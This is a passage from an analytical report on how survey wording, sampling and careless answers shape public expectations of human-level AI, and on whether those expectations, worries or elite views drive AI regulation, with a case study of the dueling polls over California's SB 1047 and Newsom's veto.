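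The public's median answers to the fixed-date version were 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. In the fixed-probability version, the median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The two sets of answers disagree badly about the end of the century. The fixed-date answers in 2024 implied a 40% chance of no such AI by 2100, while the fixed-probability answers implied only a 10% chance of none by 2075.

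To compare the versions year by year, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They had planned to use gamma curves, as Zhang and Dafoe did, but found them too inflexible. Instead they tried a series of more flexible curves and accepted one only if it came within a year, or one percentage point, of everything the person had said. About 9% of respondents fitted none of the curves and dropped out of this part of the analysis. For the public, the average probabilities were:

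| By the year | Fixed-date version | Fixed-probability version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22% | 5% | 17 |
| 2030 | 34% | 18% | 16 |
| 2034 | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 2050 | 51% | 54% | −3 |
| 2100 | 64% | 78% | −14 |

The two curves cross shortly before 2050, and the researchers found no significant difference between the versions in the dates at which people reached a 50% chance. The effect may therefore matter little for a survey that reports only a 50% date, but it could make estimates of the chance of something happening within a few years quite inaccurate.

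The near-term gap probably comes from what each version suggests to respondents. Asking for the chance that such an AI exists *today* implies that it might, and at least a quarter of the people who saw this version gave 25% or more. Asking for the year in which there is a 10% likelihood that such an AI "will exist" suggests a future date, and at least three-quarters of respondents wrote 2027 or later, although the answer box accepted any year from 1950.

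The long-term gap has a simpler cause. The fixed-probability version had no "never" option, so people who doubted that AI would ever have experiences still had to name a year. The researchers also asked everyone for the chance that it would never happen, and the public's median answer was 25%. Someone who gives that answer can't consistently name a year by which AI has a 90% chance of having experiences, yet almost everyone whose answers the researchers used named one.

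In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the American public gave a 54% chance of human-level AI within ten years. If the effect were similar here, it would lower that estimate by about 9 points, to about 45%. That is still far above the 10% that AI researchers gave for the same span in 2023.

Asking people to choose from a list of periods also changes their answers. In the earlier question about eight capacities, 54% of the public chose 2024 or 2034 as the year by which an AI would more likely than not have subjective experience. But in the fixed-date version, half of the respondents gave 2034 a chance of 30% or less. Part of the difference may come from the longer definition, which mentioned pleasure and pain, that people had read before answering the fixed-date version. The list also had no option between 2034 and "2100 or later", so a person who expected such AI in about 2050 had to choose one of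 those, and 2034 was much closer.

### Giving a date for something that may be impossible

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports the answers to two questions about sentient AI that the AIMS researchers asked the same people in 2023. One began "If you had to guess" and asked how many years it would be until AI was sentient. People could enter a number or say that AI was already sentient or never would be, and 10% said never. The other asked whether AI could ever be sentient, and 38% said yes, 24% said no and 38% were not sure.

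The share of respondents ruling out sentient AI more than doubled when they were asked whether it was possible instead of when it would arrive, even though the possibility question also offered a "not sure" option. About 90% answered the timing question with a date or "already", but only 38% said sentient AI was possible. At least half of the sample therefore gave a date for something they would not say could happen.

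By contrast, the share saying that AI was *already* sentient hardly depended on the format. It was 20% in the question about years and 19% in a separate question with a "not sure" option. The share saying that human-level AI already exists may be similarly stable across formats, although it clearly depends on how a poll defines the term.

The finding on sentient AI is probably the best available evidence on why the Swedish result differs, because the Swedish questionnaire began with a yes-or-no question and the American polls went straight to the date. If going straight to the date affects answers about human-level AI as much as it affected answers about sentient AI, it could account for most of the 35-point gap between the two countries, even before allowing for the stricter Swedish definition.

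### Likely to match people, and likely never to surpass them

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.3 points, so the published margin presumably allows for weighting. It implies that the sample was about as informative as 1,000 equally weighted people.

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports survey responses to five statements. In the survey, 64% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a ...", and 61% thought the same of the statement that AI will continue to improve "but it will never surpass human intelligence". These shares add up to 125%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of respondents thought both statements were likely.

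The two statements could both be true, because AI could reach the human level and stop there. Respondents were also judging how likely each statement was, so someone who gave each a 60% chance would be consistent as long as they saw at least a 20% chance of both coming true.

It is still odd to think a computer could do every intellectual task without surpassing human intelligence. Computers already work faster than people and can run in many copies, so such a machine would surpass humans at least in speed and quantity. Respondents who hold this view may be using "intelligence" to mean more than performing tasks, such as wisdom or feeling.

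Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. Of those polled, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so *intellectually advanced* that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have thought this likely and also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. People do lose control of less intelligent things, such as computer viruses, but the poll asked specifically about losing control because of AI's intellect.

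The other two statements were that AI would help to solve problems like cancer and climate change (60% said "likely") and that it would destroy humanity (53%). All five statements got a majority, with only 11 points between the highest and the lowest, which suggests that many people were simply inclined to say "likely". The statement that AI would never surpass people also said that it would "continue to improve", and respondents who were sure of that first half may have said "likely" because of it. A commentator could use this poll to show that most Americans expect human-level AI, or that most expect AI to stay below people, but either claim would be misleading without the other answers.

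### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic explanation for such results in the 1960s, using a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues many people changed sides, but the answers from 1956 matched those from 1960 about as well as they matched those from 1958. If people had really been changing their minds, answers given four years apart should have matched less well than answers given two years apart.

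Converse concluded that on such issues the public was a mixture of people with firm opinions and people who answered more or less at random, whose answers he called non-attitudes. If 60% of a sample never change their answer and 40% toss a coin each time, about 20% will switch sides between any two interviews, however far apart they are. The 2026 Annenberg survey can't show whether views about AI's future fit this pattern, because it interviewed people only twice and the test requires three rounds.

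John Zaller offered a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his view, most people have many half-formed and conflicting ideas about an issue. When asked a survey question, they quickly average the few that come to mind, which depend on that week's news and the preceding questions. A man who has just used a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet might say that human-level AI is two years away. A week later, after the same chatbot has given him a false train timetable, he might say thirty years. His answers aren't random, but he didn't have a settled forecast before he was asked.

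The theory suits questions about human-level AI well, because few people have any reason to settle on a date before a pollster asks for one. Dreksler and colleagues cite Zaller when they warn that people who have given little thought to AI and subjective experience may not answer consistently. Their respondents were only moderately confident in their own forecasts. On a scale from 0 to 100, median confidence was 52 among the public and 51 among AI researchers.

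Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best-known reply in *The Rational Public*, also published in 1992. They argued that individual answers may be shaky, but when pollsters pool thousands of them, the random errors largely cancel and the result reflects the views of people who have real opinions. Suppose 70 people in 100 toss a coin between yes and no, and 24 of the other 30 say yes. The poll will show about 59% for yes, which is lower than the 80% among people with a real opinion but still correctly shows that most of them favor yes.

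Pooling also makes any change look smaller. If support among the 30 people with real opinions fell by 10 points, the poll result would fall by only 3. A large shift among people who follow AI closely could therefore have gone unnoticed between Public First's two American polls.

The argument also depends on the errors pointing in different directions. If most people get their idea of AI from the same films, or have just read the same paragraph about what Google and OpenAI are building, their errors will lean the same way, and a larger sample won't help. Random answers about arrival dates also don't cancel out around the true date, because they spread over whatever list of answers the pollster wrote. Public First offered 11 answers, of which three put human-level AI before 2040, so people choosing at random would have picked one of those three 27% of the time. A list with more early periods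 would have given a higher figure with no change in anyone's beliefs.

Surveys are better evidence for comparisons than for the dates themselves. When pollsters ask similar samples identical questions, the same distortions should affect each sample, so a large difference between groups or years probably reflects a real difference in expectations. The 55% figure alone is much less informative.

### Volunteers, careless answers and false ones

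Most of these surveys relied at least partly on opt-in panels. A 2023 Pew Research Center comparison of online samples found that opt-in samples missed known figures for the US population by about 6 points on average, and probability-based panels by about 3. Nobody can measure the corresponding error for expectations about human-level AI, because no official statistics record when people expect it. But the two volunteer samples in the 2024 AIMS comparison differed by 6 points on whether sentient AI already existed, a gap similar in size to the opt-in error Pew found.

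Some volunteers also answer falsely, usually to finish quickly and collect the payment. In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true share is practically zero. People who click "yes" to everything most distort results that should be small, such as the share who believe something outlandish.

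As an attention check, Dreksler and colleagues hid in a short paragraph an instruction to select 2021 as the current year, though it was 2024. Only 12 of 838 people (1.4%) failed, which ended the survey for them. That is reassuring, but passing shows only that someone read one paragraph at the start, and experienced panel members learn to recognise such checks.

Careless respondents can push the result of a poll like Public First's up or down, depending on how they click. Suppose they make up 7% of the sample, an invented figure. If they choose at random from the 11 answers, they lower the share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s from 57% among attentive respondents to the reported 55%. If they all click "already happened" because it comes first, they raise that share from about 52% to 55%, and the share saying "already" from 23% to 28%. Pollsters can detect the second problem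 by reversing the order of the list for half of the sample.

These errors are worth correcting, but they are too small to explain the main disagreements. Carelessness on this scale changes the result by 2 to 5 points and the type of panel by perhaps 6, while the definition can change it by 60.

### What a good arrival question would look like

A better question would start by describing human-level AI in terms people can check against their own experience, such as "Think of a single AI system that can do any task an experienced office worker does on a computer, at least as well and without help." This description leaves out physical work and feelings, which respondents otherwise include or exclude as they please. The question should not mention which companies are building such a system or what researchers think of its prospects.

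The pollster would then ask whether such a system exists now, offering the answers "yes", "no, but it will one day", "no, and it never will" and "not sure". People who are not sure could say in a follow-up which way they lean. This separates people who think the system already exists from those making a forecast, and it lets doubters say so before the pollster asks them for a date.

Respondents who expect the system in the future would next estimate the chance that it will exist by the end of 2030, 2040 and 2060. A random half could instead name the year by which they see an even chance. If the two halves gave very different dates, the form of the question would have had a large effect on the answers. Giving three percentages is hard for people who rarely think in probabilities, so the researchers would need to test the wording on a small group first and find out what people meant by "50%".

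The sample should come from a probability-based panel, and the published table should show every answer as a share of everyone asked. Interviewing the same several hundred people three times over a year would allow Converse's test and show how many held a lasting view.

The first results from a new question could not be compared with any earlier ones, which is a serious drawback. The simplest remedy is to give Public First's original wording to a separate random part of the sample. The difference between the two groups would show how much the new wording changes the result, and answers to the old wording would show whether expectations have moved since 2024.

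## From expecting human-level AI to wanting and getting regulation

For public expectations about human-level AI to affect the law, people who expect the technology soon have to want something different from the government because of it. Some of them then have to care enough to vote or write to a representative, and officials have to respond. Even a perfect poll of when people expect human-level AI would not show whether this happens.

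Only some of the people who come to expect human-level AI soon will want regulation, and fewer will act on that view. Suppose news about AI persuades an extra 10% of American adults that human-level AI will arrive within five years. If one in five of them comes to favour stricter regulation, and one in ten of those does something about it, that is 0.2% of adults, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. But that is still about half a million people, and Congress would notice if they all wrote letters. Politicians may even act before the letters arrive, because they try to guess what voters will care about at the next election.

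### Telling people a date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who had co-written the 2018 survey of Americans, tested whether people want different policies when they are told AI could replace workers sooner. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they supported.

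The shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the researchers combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group but no difference in policy preferences.

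When each group was compared separately with the control group, only the one that read "2060" was significantly more worried, perhaps because a distant date seemed more believable. According to the university's article, shorter timelines also made people slightly more anxious. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract or the 2060 result.

The university's accounts give the direction of these effects but not their size. With about 610 people in each group and support near 50%, a difference between two groups must reach about 5.6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 8 points. Dates therefore probably don't have a large effect on policy preferences, but an effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

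A message about dates can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with policy:

effect of the message on support = years by which it moves the expected date × change in support per year

UC Merced reports that the texts did not meaningfully change respondents' estimates of when job losses would occur. If the texts barely changed those estimates, they could barely change support for regulation that way, however strongly the expected date affects support. Suppose a text brings the average expected date forward by one year, and each year adds one point to support for regulation. The experiment would almost certainly miss that one-point increase, yet support would rise by ten points if the same people came to expect the technology ten years sooner.

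Some respondents may also have already expected human-level AI soon, before they read anything. In the AIMS survey a year earlier, the median guess was that it would arrive in five years. Someone who already expects it in 2028 would find a forecast of 2030 mildly reassuring. The experiment is strong evidence that campaigners gain little by announcing a date, but weaker evidence that dates don't matter to people who believe them.

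### What people think AI will do

In surveys, support for regulation is more clearly linked to what people think AI will do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey linked support for developing high-level machine intelligence to the outcome people expected from it.

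Such correlations don't show what causes what. Someone who dislikes new technology in general may call AI dangerous and want it regulated. Trends have the same weakness. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner and also became more supportive of banning it. ChatGPT was released in between and could explain both changes.

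An experiment on the consequences of AI gives firmer evidence. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A control group read nothing, and the others each read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

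In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Menon and Zhang's smaller experiment would more likely than not have detected an effect of 6.7 points, but not one of 2.6.

Each statement also promised policies, which confounds the comparison. In the pessimistic one, the politician promised to protect workers, and that promise alone may have made intervention more attractive. The work is also a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Still, it suggests that telling people what AI will do to jobs affects their opinions more than telling them when.

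Alarm about one danger also doesn't seem to reduce people's concern about others. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others read headlines about present threats. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) concluded in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that the catastrophic headlines did not draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

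People can also want early action on something they consider distant. Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans about regulating AI that has subjective experience. On a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers mean more agreement, the average response was 0.81 for governments passing regulation now and 0.01 for waiting until such systems existed or were about to. Yet half of those who gave a probability that such systems would exist by 2034 put it at 30% or less.

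### From an opinion to a signature

Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people would act. About 43% of respondents said they intended to sign one of three petitions, but only around 3% did so when the survey ended with a link to Change.org.

Part of the drop must come from the inconvenience of visiting another website and signing publicly. The researchers calculate that a 3% rate would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but most Americans will never have a researcher give them the link.

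Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced people's willingness to sign in support of a policy by about 3 points, even though the balanced statement made them more likely to want government intervention. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have said so little about AI, because a politician who raises the subject may change opinions without gaining active supporters.

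Other researchers expect the subject to become more political if people decide who is losing. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that parties' ability to exploit AI will depend on whom the public believes it helps and harms. Familiar harms also seem to work better in campaign messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised them most, and those about human extinction least. Voters can worry about jobs or children without expecting human-level AI.

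### Whether governments follow opinion

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* treats it as well established that democratic policymakers respond to public demand, "at least in critical constituencies", but the research is more divided than this suggests.

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy had changed within about a year. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22% and not at all in 33%. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Policy matched opinion more often when the shifts were large and lasting, and on issues people cared about.

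Page and Shapiro studied changes in opinion, but support for AI regulation has mostly been high and steady. Annenberg found no clear change between spring and summer 2026 in the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little about AI. Public expectations of when human-level AI will arrive have barely changed either.

A flat line in a poll can still hide a response. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien argued that people asked whether they want "more" of a policy compare what they have with what they want:

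R = P\* − P

P\* is the level of policy a person wants, P is the level they think exists, and R, which is P\* − P, is how much more they ask for. Suppose a voter wants AI rules with a strictness of 6 out of 10 and thinks the current rules are at 3, so R is 3. News about AI then raises her ideal to 8, and R rises to 5. Congress passes a law that she thinks brings the rules to 7, and R falls to 1. A pollster who asked only whether the government was doing enough would record less demand than at the start, even though her ideal has risen from 6 to 8.

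Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending, where support for more spending fell after spending rose. The model works only if people notice what governments do, which is doubtful for technical rules about AI models. If it applies, and a law passes and fewer people then say there is "too little" regulation, the drop would be a sign of success rather than lost interest.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose preferences influence policy. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from polls between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government had adopted each within four years. When they looked only at the preferences of people with middle incomes, changes with more support were more likely to be adopted. The chance of adoption was roughly 64 percentage points higher at the highest level of support than at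 the lowest (a coefficient of 0.64).

Once the analysis included the preferences of people at the 90th percentile of income and the positions of interest groups, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Middle-income people had often got what they wanted, but apparently because affluent people wanted it too, as the two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78.

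The main replies are also based on that correlation. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that when two groups want much the same things, policy can serve both equally well, regardless of which group has the influence. Omar Bashir pointed out the same year that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 cases in which majorities of the two income groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way in 53% of them.

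A majority can be as small as 51% to 49%, so many of those 185 disagreements were slight. Gilens had earlier found that policy followed the affluent when the groups were at least 10 points apart. The replies seem right that most Americans usually get about as much of what they want as the affluent do, but that doesn't mean ordinary voters have much independent influence.

If affluent Americans also want AI regulated, the dispute about income matters less here than the figure for interest groups, because AI companies can afford to lobby for years on a single bill. The bias towards the status quo also applies no matter who wants the change. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public supported passed only about 43% of the time. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll who wanted heavy regulation had endorsed a general approach rather than a bill, so they had even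 less reason to expect a law.

### What legislators know and expect

Politicians can't follow public opinion if they misjudge it. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked thousands of candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, to estimate support for policies in their districts. Candidates from both parties overestimated how conservative voters were, and Republicans made larger errors, of 20 points or more on some issues. Conservative voters contacted Republican politicians more often, which may explain part of the error. A legislator who hears about AI mainly from companies or campaigners could similarly overestimate or underestimate public support for regulating it.

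Telling legislators what their constituents think sometimes affects how they vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a state budget proposal and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered similar information to state legislators around the country, only about 11% looked at it, and the offer did not make legislators' estimates of their constituents' opinions more accurate.

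Surveys of politicians contain little about when they expect human-level AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of 108 British MPs on their optimism, their concerns and particular uses of AI. In it, 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications. Forty Ohio state legislators answered a March 2026 poll, and Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes confusion among them about how to regulate AI and who should do it.

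Congressional aides seem to have firmer views. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of aides surveyed, including 77% of those working for Republicans, looked to government rather than private industry to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% favoured a combination of federal and state rules.

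IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* is the closest thing to a forecast from officials. Most of the 111 expected AGI-like systems within a few years, but they work on national security, and many of them have never held elected office.

A blogger tried to fill the gap for Congress by using one language model to collect each member's public statements on AI and another to score them. *What Washington Says About AGI* identifies roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously and 151 for whom the search found no substantial quotes. The blogger calls the scores noisy, and members' public statements can differ from their private beliefs and their votes.

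About a third of the named members were worried mainly about losing a race with China, not about the safety of AGI. A politician who expects AGI soon may therefore want fewer restrictions, so that American companies build it first. Others want more restrictions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at a House hearing on China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said no AI from either country should be released until "we know it's safe". If voters divide in the same way, their reactions could cancel out in a poll even though the date matters to each of them.

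### Expectations, worries or elites

The experimental results are compatible with the view that public expectations push policy. Reading a single paragraph about 2026 or 2060 is likely to affect people far less than watching AI take over parts of their job for two years. Expectations formed through that experience may be strong enough to change votes, and Page and Shapiro found that governments most reliably followed larger shifts in opinion. Politicians may also anticipate how voters will react. Legislators have little reason to write rules for AGI if their voters regard it as science fiction, so public belief that AGI is coming may be necessary for regulation, even if that belief stays stable.

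The weakness of this case is that expectations have been too steady to explain recent changes in public opinion. The public's expected dates hardly moved between 2018 and 2025, while support for banning sentient AI grew, as did opposition to local data centres in 2026. People can object to a data centre because of its effects on their area, whatever they think about AGI. These changes are easier to explain if worry about AI and attention to it matter and expected dates do not, and most of the available evidence on what the public wants fits this explanation best.

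This evidence is less informative about what governments do. Company leaders, experts and the press may shape both public opinion and policy, so the two can move together without either causing the other. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes Congress's reliance on industry briefings and fellows. In the full GovAI report (2019) on their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe observed that public opinion had not yet shaped much of the discussion of AI policy.

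In Britain, campaigners have sought regulation by lobbying lawmakers directly rather than through voters. By July 2026, more than 125 lawmakers had backed a campaign led by the pressure group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government, which controls the legislative timetable, replied that this was not the right approach.

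Menon and Zhang's result also counts against this view, because their respondents hardly changed their minds after reading experts' predictions. Experts' influence on public expectations must therefore be slow or weak. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also argues that the technology industry can't settle how society will share the gains from AGI before the public has decided what it wants. Elites may have more influence over which bills advance than over what the public thinks of those bills.

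Evidence that separates the three explanations has to come from occasions when dates, worries and the opinions of leaders move differently.

| What happens | If expectations push policy | If worry and salience push policy | If leaders, experts and the press shape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's expected date moves earlier, but worry does not rise | Demand for new policy rises, and bills follow | Little changes | Little changes unless prominent people take up the issue |
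| An accident raises worry, but not the expected date | Little changes | Demand rises, and bills follow | The response depends on how leaders and the press interpret the accident |
| Company leaders stop warning about AGI, but voters' experience of AI stays the same | Demand lasts as long as expectations do | Demand lasts as long as worry does | Worry fades, and bills stall |

Ordinary polls can't provide this evidence, because pollsters interview different people each time and rarely ask in the same survey when people expect human-level AI, how worried they are and how they vote. Researchers would need to interview the same people every few months and compare when their answers changed with the timing of press coverage and the progress of bills. Exit polls, such as those from the 2026 midterms, can show whether AI mattered to voters on the day, but not why.

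A version of the New Mexico experiment would more directly test how officials respond. Researchers could send one random group of legislators their constituents' expected dates for human-level AI, send another group the same constituents' worries about it, and send a control group nothing. If only the legislators who received the worries then sponsored more bills or changed their votes, this would suggest that worry has the effect commentators often attribute to the dates.

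## Polls in the fights over state AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Campaign groups commissioned many of the best-known polls on AI regulation, hoping legislators would take notice. Daniel Colson founded one such group, the AI Policy Institute, in 2023. A September 2023 press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, describes the institute's mission as channelling how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The institute's polls are real surveys, but it chooses the questions and which answers to publicise.

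### A poll on preventing superintelligence

YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the institute between 2 and 6 September 2023. The most quoted result first appeared in Vox, which reported that 63% wanted regulation to aim at actively preventing superintelligence and concluded that Americans mostly don't want it. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* adds that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know.

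PC Gamer's headline says respondents wanted to stop superintelligence "from ever being achieved". But according to a description quoted in the article, the poll asked whether regulation should have the goal of "delaying" superintelligence. Someone who would welcome superintelligence in 2060 but not in 2030 could support delay and reject permanent prevention. The 63% therefore shows that most voters wanted to hold superintelligence back, but is weak evidence that they wanted a permanent ban.

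The poll also tested the argument that slowing down would let China get ahead. According to Vox, a majority rejected the argument in each of five differently worded questions. In one, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. Colson told Vox that the lopsided results surprised him and showed a large disconnect between the AI laboratories and the public.

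In its first poll, of 1,001 voters in July 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked when human-level AI would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI*, which labels the institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization", 54% expected AGI within five years and 24% expected it to take longer. The institute's home page displays the 54% without a date, so a visitor in December 2026 would naturally take it to mean AGI by the end of 2031 rather than by July 2028.

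The announcement of that first poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, contains a more obvious mistake. It contrasts 72% who wanted to slow AI development with 8% who wanted to speed it up, but AI Impacts lists these figures under different questions. The first question split 72% to 12%, and the second, which followed brief arguments, split 82% to 8%. The error is small, but it made the result look more one-sided than the first question's answers or wording justified.

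The September release from Colson's group acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) estimated that AI was the most important issue for fewer than 1% of people.

### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024, polls could influence a specific bill, California's SB 1047. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety plans from developers that spent more than $100 million training an AI model. The state could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry best practice if the developer's model caused or imminently threatened serious harm.

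Supporters and opponents published very different results:

| Poll in California, 2024 | Respondents | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 residents | 59 | 20 |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28 | 46 |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62 | 25 |

In the July poll, published as the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warnings about lost innovation and harm to small developers. The text also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable.

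The opponents' poll was much less balanced. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives its full wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency, could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might lead companies to leave the state. The question did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm, or the $100 million threshold, which few small startups could have reached.

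The California Chamber of Commerce promoted this result just before the final votes, according to The American Prospect, which obtained the questions. Wiener called the poll a manipulative "push poll". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign tactic that spreads damaging claims disguised as a survey, often without recording the answers. Bold Decision recorded and published the answers, so this was a real poll with a heavily slanted question. After reading that question, 28% of respondents still supported the bill.

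The September poll was meant to settle the dispute. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Their main question listed the bill's audits, its new regulatory board and the attorney general's power to sue. It included both the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons and the opponents' strongest argument, that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies.

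The 62% to 25% result was close to that of the institute's July poll, so the July wording probably didn't inflate support by much, although opinion could also have changed over the summer. The 34-point gap in support between the joint poll and the Chamber's is far too large to be sampling error, and the slanted description is the most likely explanation.

Support in the joint poll weakened as respondents heard more from opponents. When they compared longer arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they also learned who stood on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%, and the lead had fallen from 37 points to 15. A well-funded campaign against the bill might therefore have reduced public support considerably, though probably not to the 28% support the Chamber reported.

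Other polls served more immediate purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the July results while the bill was moving through the legislature. In August the AI Policy Institute released *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, which it aimed at amendments proposed by Anthropic. Support for four of the bill's elements was 9 or 10 points higher than in July:

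- safety measures for advanced models: 74% in July, 83% in August
- cybersecurity protections and other precautions: 73%, then 83%
- an emergency shutdown capability: 73%, then 82%
- liability for catastrophic harm: 70%, then 80%

Such a uniform rise within a month looks more like the result of a different sample or format than of people separately changing their minds about each element. In July, about a fifth of respondents answered "not sure" on each element, so a format that discouraged that answer could have produced most of the increase.

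Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047, also published a national poll of 1,136 voters, most of whom could not vote for or against the state's governor, Gavin Newsom. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of respondents wanted him to sign the bill.

### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by comfortable margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models according to their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of large ones. He wanted rules that took account of where people used AI and what decisions it made.

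Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The phrase suggests measuring how fast AI is improving, which is a task for experts. His message cites no polls and no predictions, from the public or anyone else, of when human-level AI will arrive.

Critics of the bill had feared that it would damage the development of open models, which outsiders can download and modify (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would stifle innovation. In his message, Newsom shared the worry about innovation but didn't mention open models, so the message doesn't cover all the arguments he had heard.

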